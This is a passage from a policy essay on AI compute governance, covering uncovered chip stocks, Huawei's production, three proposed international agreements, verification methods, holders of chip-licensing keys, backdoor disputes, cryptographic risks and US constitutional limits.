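One-sixteenth of the world's AI chips would still be enough for many large training runs. On the Epoch AI figures used earlier, the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 2.5-fold annual growth would bring that to about 55 million at the end of 2026. If every chip sold from January 2027 had the new control, the 55 million older H100-equivalents could still fill about 1,700 clusters of 32,000 chips, each able to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Starting from the lower figure of 15 million in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100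 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* would reduce the number of clusters by about a third.

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. About 160,000 H100s, or 0.3 per cent of the uncovered stock, could do that in 90 days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which is still less than 5 per cent of the uncovered stock.

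Owners will retire many old chips, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Belfield (2025) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this makes the best chips hard to stockpile, since a company that can't buy new ones soon falls behind the frontier. This is a good argument about commercial competition, but a government trying to keep a fixed dangerous ability out of reach also has to allow for better algorithms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use an estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, close to the rate given earlier. After three years, the old chips would make up only a sixteenth of the total, but they could produce 27 times as many models of that ability as before.

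The problem would grow while the control was being developed, because companies would keep selling chips without it. If the trend continued, the uncovered stock would reach 220 million H100-equivalents by mid-2028 and 2.2 billion by the end of 2030. Growth may well slow before then, but until it does, every nine months of delay doubles the number of chips that a mandate would not cover.

Scher and colleagues conclude that any agreement must include a way to find existing chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Epoch AI said in September 2026 that its public database of data centres covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing, at 86 sites. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary commercial data centres, but inspectors would have to find all of it to confirm this.

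### Chips made in China

Huawei is the main designer of AI chips outside the American supply chain. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will have roughly a twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's. The longer report from Epoch AI forecasts about 1.5 million Huawei chips, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s, and 5.9 million Nvidia chips, equal to 23 million H100s. These figures compare rated speeds, and the gap in use is probably wider because Huawei's software is less mature.

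High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips it makes in 2026 will depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and that half will use a slower kind of memory instead. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also keep the best lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

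Even a small share is a risk. In the same forecast, Huawei's output for 2026 could fill about 27 clusters of the size in the earlier examples, and no American mandate would apply to any of them.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the site's cooling units in satellite images and used the amount of heat the units could remove to estimate the power of the computers inside. They used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips the company had installed. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They put this at about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. It would be about 5 per cent using the higher Epoch AI figure for Colossus 2 given earlier, 1.5 million.

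Horinger also gets less computing from its electricity than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power capacity of its computers at 170 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts that of Colossus 2's computers at about 946. Colossus 2 has 14 times the computing capacity with 5.6 times the power, so it gets about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt. China has plenty of electricity, so it can tolerate inefficient chips more easily than a shortage of chips.

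Even so, at the efficiency assumed earlier, Horinger could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Huawei's software might slow the run, but the site is already large enough for the kind of run that American and European thresholds cover.

### Whether mandates would send buyers to Huawei

The American chip industry warns that on-chip controls would damage trust in its products, which could lead customers to buy elsewhere. For now, few other chips are available. Replacing a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would take 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what Huawei is expected to make. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that China's own shortage will get worse, which would leave Huawei little to export.

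Switching would also be expensive for anyone training models. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for which it assumes a price of $20,000. The Nvidia chip does about 3.4 times as much low-precision arithmetic per dollar, and a control that added 5 per cent to its price would barely reduce that advantage. But the two chips may offer equal memory speed per dollar, which often matters more for running a finished model. Customers who mainly run models would have less reason to stay with Nvidia, if Huawei could supply them.

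The best available evidence of how buyers would respond to chip controls is the behaviour of Chinese companies, though it mostly concerns sales bans. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them and otherwise train on Chinese ones at extra cost. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about one gigawatt, for which Huawei is one of the few options because Nvidia's best chips can't legally be sold in China. Refusing to sell a chip clearly creates business for competitors, and selling it with a built-in control should create less, unless buyers think the control lets a foreign government switch off their computers.

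A control could even increase American sales if it replaced a ban. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could allow more exports if they could verify how customers used the chips. But the Council on Foreign Relations warns that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, exported in 2026, would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If the verification then failed, China would already have the chips.

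### Three proposed agreements

An international agreement could apply the same rules to old chips, new chips and Chinese chips. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the treaty with the 16-chip limit mentioned earlier, to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it is safe to do so. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would offer access to the best chips in return for safe practices. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Global Compute Pause Button, a collection of controls that would halt training above a set size.

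| Proposal | What it counts | Who inspects | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training FLOP, and clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | A technical body under a council of the United States and China; national intelligence agencies also gather evidence | Diplomacy and sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |
| Belfield | State-of-the-art chips, each with an entry in a registry, and frontier training runs | An International AI Agency, with random audits from chip factories to data centres | Members stop exporting the best chips to that country until it complies |
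| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training FLOP, cluster speed, and the movement of chips | Auditors and inspectors who review supply chains and computing logs | Chips stop at a built-in limit; regulators seize chips or fine data centres |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the strictest limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Models trained before the agreement could receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

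The draft would give countries 120 days to move every existing cluster above the 16-chip limit into monitored facilities. Police and intelligence agencies would use sales records, power data, whistleblowers and inspections to look for clusters that had not been moved. Sixteen H100s would cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the cluster limit supports the ban. But they would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so an owner could use an unmonitored cluster for a run that needed approval.

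Better algorithms would weaken the cluster limit too. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues don't want to monitor home computers, so they would restrict research into better training methods instead. They admit that this is normally a bad idea. They also accept that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, and that no government has the political will for it yet.

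Al Ramiah and colleagues mention much higher figures from other proposals as examples, with a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP for a training run and a cluster speed of 10^20 FLOP per second. These would work badly together, because a cluster just below that speed, running at 40 per cent of its peak, would reach the training ceiling in about three days. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the limits, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of compute.

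The Pause Button also depends on new hardware more than the other two schemes do. Caps built into chips would stop a forbidden run without waiting for an inspector. Existing chips have no such caps, so the scheme would have to rely on registries, audits and fines for those.

The agreement Belfield proposes needs the fewest participants, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in chip production. The registry could start with reports from six companies, and whoever last held a missing chip would be responsible for it. Belfield leaves old chips to become obsolete, which is a weakness if a few thousand of them will eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.

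Withholding chips would put pressure on a country that imports them, such as the United Arab Emirates. It would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of them, or on a country with a large stock and its own factories. Belfield recognises that the scheme could encourage smuggling and Chinese production, and that excluded countries could resent others being allowed the technology.

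### Whether China takes part

Belfield disagrees with Scher and colleagues mainly about China. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, given Chinese anger over export controls and Western fears of espionage. Scher and colleagues consider China's participation essential. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries made an agreement but nobody enforced it elsewhere, it might last a couple of years before another country caught up.

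Epoch AI estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. An agreement that left out this share might still encourage good practice, but it could not prevent every dangerous training run, since Horinger alone could carry out several a year.

But bringing China in creates a problem with inspections. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the two-member council approves challenge inspections, which are visits to a site where someone suspects cheating. The council can act only by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely more on each country's own intelligence, which doesn't need the other's permission. Refusing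 an inspection would itself look suspicious, but if the site were a rival's largest data centre, that suspicion might end the agreement without settling whether anyone had broken it.

### Which checks could work now

Ansari found in 2026 that the hardware controls most useful for a treaty are the least developed. These are on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training, and enforcement built into the chip. A rival government can't rely on a cloud company's records the way a domestic regulator often can.

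Ansari also argues that hardware controls are practical only while a few firms make the chips. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will lag until at least 2030, which suggests that they are still practical. But on the published timeline, the controls wouldn't have wide coverage until 2032 at the earliest, even if development began in January 2027.

The 2025 study by Baker and colleagues is more hopeful. They drew on 18 expert interviews and describe six separate ways, or layers, of checking compliance:

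- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network cables between them
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think each layer could eventually verify an agreement by itself, and that using several together would protect against the failure of one. Some of the taps and sensors wouldn't require new chips.

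The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Baker and colleagues also think the three technical layers need much more research. They add the three layers that depend on people, which governments could use with little preparation. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, so interviewers would have a fairly small group to cover.

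Several layers of detection help most when they fail for different reasons. Nobody has measured the real chances, but if whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 87.5 per cent. A government that could frighten its researchers into silence would defeat the first two at once and cut the chance of exposure to 50 per cent.

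Baker and colleagues also limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for months. Their layers might expose a secret version of the 32,000-chip cluster, but they weren't designed to find a 17-chip cluster that broke the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

### The comparison with nuclear inspection

All these proposals borrow from the control of nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Belfield proposes pairing the Secure Chips Agreement with a similar agency for AI. Large data centres, like enrichment plants, are expensive and hard to hide. The supply of chips is even more concentrated than the supply of nuclear goods. Each nuclear good under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while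 many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

The history of nuclear inspections suggests that an AI treaty could take years to put into practice. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but didn't agree on its model for inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until the early 1970s. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Scher and colleagues argue that the world could survive those failures but might not survive one failure with superintelligence.

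The physical differences between uranium and chips matter more. Inspectors can tell weapons-grade uranium from ordinary reactor fuel by measuring it, but a chip looks the same whether it has been used to forecast the weather or train a forbidden model. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also changes slowly. The IAEA has long used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its standard for a worrying quantity. The computing needed for a given AI ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, the IAEA's standard would have dropped below one kilogram in three years.

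Ansari's comparison with the IAEA, which detects cheating instead of preventing it, holds only if other countries have time to respond. The IAEA aims to detect within about a month any diversion of material ready for use in a weapon. In a month, a site the size of Colossus 2 could complete about 15 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. It could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in less than half an hour.

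Monthly visits would therefore be useless at such a site, so the draft gives inspectors continuous access. They could report a violation quickly, but a government willing to break the agreement openly could expel them and start training. If countries instead dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips running so that people could keep using existing AI systems.

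## Who would hold the keys

If a government expelled inspectors, its chips would still stop working when their permits ran out, as long as someone else held the signing key. Whoever held that key could also shut down any company's data centre by not renewing its permits, and whoever approves code could decide which programs people may run.

### Four possible holders

The chip maker is the easiest choice, because Nvidia already decides which firmware its data-centre chips accept. It has the staff and equipment to protect a key, although thieves took two of its code-signing certificates in 2022. But some of its customers, such as Google and Amazon, also design competing chips, and Nvidia could delay their permits for commercial reasons. A government could also give Nvidia orders, perhaps in secret, so leaving the key with the company wouldn't prevent political interference.

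A national regulator would have to follow published rules, and chip owners could challenge its decisions in court. But it would answer to politicians, and a new president could change its priorities. Foreign owners would depend on a government they can't vote out.

Under court supervision, the regulator would need a judge's approval before refusing to renew a permit. CSIS read a draft of the Chip Security Act as setting a similar limit by prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. Judges could hear a few disputed cases but not routine renewals, and a smuggled chip might keep running while a case was pending. A court that hears only the government's side may also be a weak check. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that reviews secret surveillance requests rejected about a dozen out of more than 30,000. The court's defenders say officials withdraw or amend weak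 requests before the court can reject them.

Several governments could hold the key jointly, which would do the most to reassure foreign owners. Bernabei and colleagues discuss an international body that would track chips and check how developers use them. They note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the United States to lead in creating such an agency. Setting it up could take a long time. By their chronology, the International Atomic Energy Agency started 11 years after the first American plan for international control of nuclear material, in 1946.

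### Requiring several signatures

Several organisations can share control without each having a veto. In a three-of-five scheme, five organisations each hold a key, and a chip accepts a permit that any three have signed. The simplest version stores five public keys in the chip, which counts the valid signatures. Another version splits one secret key into five shares, so the chip needs only one public key.

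Suppose the secret key is 7, as in the earlier RSA example. Whoever sets up the scheme hides it in a formula with two random numbers, here 2 and 1:

y = 7 + 2x + x²

A signing key can be split among five holders so that any three can recover it. Suppose the key is 7 and is hidden in the formula y = x² + 2x + 7. Each holder receives the value of y for a different x from 1 to 5, so the five values are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one formula of the form y = ax² + bx + c fits any three of those points, so any three holders can work it out and recover the 7. Two holders can't, because many such formulas fit any two points. Real systems use enormous numbers, and some let the holders produce a signature together without reassembling the key on one computer.

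Requiring more signatures makes misuse harder but deadlock more likely. Suppose that each holder has a 10 per cent chance of signing something improper, because of corruption, pressure or theft, and a 10 per cent chance of failing to sign a proper permit. If the holders act independently, the risks are:

| Signatures needed | Chance that enough holders sign something improper | Chance that too few sign a proper permit |
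|---|---|---|
| Only one holder exists | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five holders to sign reduces both risks from 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent, but only if the holders are independent. If three of them were agencies under the same president, the president could order them to issue or withhold a permit, and the scheme would be little safer than a single key.

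The last column also shows how easily the holders could abuse their power over the owner of a licensed chip. If a permit needs three of the five signatures, any three holders could stop the chip by refusing to sign, and if it needs four, any two could. A higher threshold therefore protects the public from improper permits but makes improper refusals easier. An agreement could set different thresholds for different decisions, such as two signatures to renew an ordinary permit and four to impose a new restriction.

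The internet's address system already works similarly. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates it, keeps the system's master signing key in secure devices at two sites. Each site has seven trusted volunteers from around the world, and staff normally need at least three of them to use the key. In February 2020 a signing session started several days late because a safe wouldn't open. That April, when the pandemic had made travel difficult, staff signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three. Signing ahead kept the system running, but nine-month permits would give little control over a stolen chip.

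People also couldn't examine every permit. In the design with thousands of small switches on each chip, the example cluster would need 320 million permits at every renewal, or 960 million signatures if three holders each signed every permit. Computers would have to sign automatically from a list of approved chips, so the holders would mainly decide whose chips to put on the list.

### Political abuse and concentrated power

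A government could use that list against a political rival, a critical newspaper or an inconvenient research group. It could do so by delaying a renewal, without announcing a ban.

Governments sometimes use licensing powers for purposes other than the official one. In August 2025 President Trump said Nvidia would give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for export licences. Export controls exist to serve national security and foreign policy, but here the government used them to bargain for money.

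Licences could also concentrate power over AI. If only a few companies could get permits for large training runs, they would face no new competitors. A government would probably exempt its own military computers. Officials who controlled the exempt computers and everyone else's permits might have more power over AI than any company has today.

Supporters can reply that five companies already hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, and that without controls, one of them might build a system that gave it far more power. That is a serious argument for some kind of control. But a newcomer can compete with a large company by raising money and buying chips, and an authority could block it by refusing a permit, however much money it raised.

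Some safeguards would make abuse easier to see. Chips could reject any permit or rule missing from a public log, as some browsers do with web certificates. Outsiders could then find favours that would otherwise stay secret, and an owner who was refused a permit could point to similar owners who got one. Anonymous permits would go further by preventing the authority from singling out a dissident, but they would also prevent it from refusing a smuggler.

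Applying the controls only above a certain cluster size would probably protect ordinary people best. A newspaper with one eight-chip server has little to fear from an authority that controls only clusters of thousands of chips. This protection would weaken if better algorithms led the authority to lower the threshold, and it wouldn't help a large cloud company that rented computers to the government's critics.

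### Stolen keys and faulty updates

The damage from a stolen key would depend on what the key signs. A thief with the permit key could keep any chip running but couldn't stop one, because a chip stops only when permits fail to arrive. A thief with the firmware key could do more damage by signing software that disables chips or spies on their owners. An attacker could also stop every chip by destroying the permit key or blocking the service that uses it. With weekly permits, the chips would all stop within about a week.

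Splitting a key helps with both theft and loss. In a three-of-five scheme, a thief has to rob three holders, and the system survives the loss of any two shares. Splitting the key gives little protection against a mistake that all the holders approve. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to repair many by hand. Releasing updates to a few machines first would limit such damage.

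The industry group TechNet warns that security features that haven't been thoroughly tested in real-world use could give attackers new ways in or make chips slower. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that the same chips would be sold in the United States and allied countries, so someone who broke a location feature might learn where government and military chips are. Supporters can reply that Nvidia's firmware key already creates much of this risk. That is a good answer about stolen keys, but a licence would add a new kind of failure, because licensed chips would soon stop working without the licensing authority, while today's chips would keep working if Nvidia disappeared.

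### The argument over backdoors

In the summer of 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chip had a backdoor, or hidden way in, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that officials were concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" functions. On 15 August, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) linked the allegations to the Chip Security Act and asked whether the United States was extending state power in the name of security. China's regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor at the time.

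Nvidia denied the allegation and opposed any future requirement for such controls. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them a gift to hackers and hostile actors, and compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. Its main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting officials listen in.

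Clipper supports only part of Nvidia's case. The government split a copy of each chip's key between two agencies, so a wiretap needed both. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could forge the data officials used to identify which key to request. This took about 65,000 attempts on average. The flaw let users keep strong encryption while preventing officials from listening, but it didn't expose their calls to hackers. It shows that careful custody of keys can't make up for a badly designed chip. Nvidia's claim that Clipper damaged users' confidence has better support, since few people bought phones with the chip.

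Nvidia accepts optional software that the customer controls, such as the "find my phone" feature on a smartphone. Its own location software for data centres is similar. The owner chooses whether to install it, and it reports where a chip is but can't disable the chip, so it is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says it doesn't want backdoors, kill switches or spyware either.

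A government mandate would change who controls the software. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to check chips' locations, but argues that a mandate would make American technology look like an instrument of the US government. A compulsory location check would only report where a chip is, so it wouldn't be a kill switch. An expiring licence would let an outsider stop a chip against its owner's wishes, even if the design were published.

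Foreign buyers would want to know how many key holders it would take to cut them off. If permits needed three of five signatures and Americans held two keys, the United States couldn't shut off a buyer's chips alone, because the other three holders could still renew the permits. Those three could also renew a smuggled chip's permit over American objections.

### When the mathematics fails

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so the statement doesn't show that the signatures used in chips are affected. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to resist future quantum computers. Both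 companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

A chip's first signature check is part of its read-only start-up program, so a software update can't change it the way it can change the cryptography on a web server. The manufacturer can include spare public keys and burn a fuse to retire one whose private key has been stolen. The spares don't help if the signature algorithm is broken, because they all use the same one. A stronger check in a later layer of software doesn't help either, since an attacker who can forge the first layer's signature can remove the later check.

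A new signature algorithm may also not fit circuits built for the old one. A signature under the US government's main post-quantum standard takes up 4,627 bytes at the strength required for its most sensitive systems, compared with 384 bytes for the RSA signatures on Nvidia's firmware. The off-switch design described earlier allows only about 9,000 logic gates for each signature checker and repeats that checker thousands of times on a chip. A broken signature algorithm wouldn't affect the design's backup circuits that compare secret bits, because those circuits don't use signatures.

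The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, raised the same problem on 2 December. Its announcement, reprinted in Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be impossible to update after purchase, so owners might have to replace the hardware. In *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, gHale (2026) quotes a security executive who says few organisations have budgeted for this. Replacing AI chips could be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculated that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

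Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. But newer algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that an AI model had helped weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. Otto reports that separate work left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the long-term future of two official standards, including the main one for signatures, although it found no practical way to break them.

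Designers could require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. They could also make the checking program replaceable, but then anyone who could authorise a replacement could remove the control. Neither choice helps chips that owners already have. If the algorithm behind a permit failed, anyone could forge permits to keep chips running, and the authority would lose control of every chip that relied on that algorithm.

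### Free speech and signed code

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and computer code can be speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government required a licence under its arms export rules. A district court sided with Bernstein in 1996, as did an appeals panel in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, stress that the case doesn't bind other courts and that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

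Other appeals courts have treated code as speech but let the government regulate what it does. In 2001, one upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that people write to train AI, but not a model's parameters, which nobody uses to express ideas. They think the amendment does not cover hardware. Scher, who worked on the draft treaty with the 16-chip limit, favours strict controls, but their paper includes several arguments against its own position.

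On this reasoning, a limit on cluster size would be easier to defend than a rule that an official must approve every program. Mark and Scher say that a licensing system for speech generally needs clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and that the government must justify each refusal. A rule about running code might be easier to defend than one about publishing it, which was the issue in Bernstein's case. Courts haven't decided whether the Constitution protects a "right to compute", the subject of Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*. A 2025 Montana law limits state restrictions on private computing but doesn't bind the federal government.

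The government may also have trouble forcing a company to write the control software. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to help it get into a dead terrorist's iPhone, and Apple argued that an order to write software for this would be compelled speech. The FBI paid someone else to open the phone before a court ruled on that argument. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) argues that requiring cloud companies to build decryption tools would probably be unconstitutional, but that the government can probably require factual reports, such as when a training run took place and how much computing it used. Requiring a company to judge whether a customer's model is dangerous would be harder to defend, because that judgment is an opinion.

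### Searches and agency powers

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that it doesn't protect the list of numbers a person dials, because the caller has already given them to the phone company. Lu expects courts to treat a cloud company's records of chip use the same way, but to protect the encrypted data and models that customers store with it. The law scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption doesn't by itself create a right to privacy, any more than writing in a foreign language does. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since given digital data more protection, but no court has settled the question for AI training.

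A cloud company that reports what it already knows is acting as a private business. Lu warns that if the law made the company search customers' files, courts might treat it as a government agent and apply the Fourth Amendment to the search. Courts also disagree about whether customers give up their privacy by accepting terms of service. A meter inside a company's own chip raises a different problem, because the owner hasn't handed the information to anyone else.

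Officials can sometimes avoid these limits by buying data instead of demanding it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants to stop the government from buying bulk data from brokers. Without such a ban, officials might be able to learn who uses which chips from brokers as well as from a licensing authority's records.

An agency needs authority from Congress. The Commerce Department already has broad powers over exports, but Mark and Scher conclude that a system for approving AI models would need a new law. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. A licence that could stop most of the country's AI chips would almost certainly give an agency that kind of power.

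Mark and Scher see little risk that courts would strike down such a system for denying companies a fair procedure, but they advise regulators to define clearly what developers are entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Expiring chip licences would make that harder. Someone buying a new chip can accept the licence as a condition of sale, but if the government used a firmware update to add one to a chip already sold without it, the owner could argue that the government had taken away the use of their property. Courts haven't ruled on a case like that.
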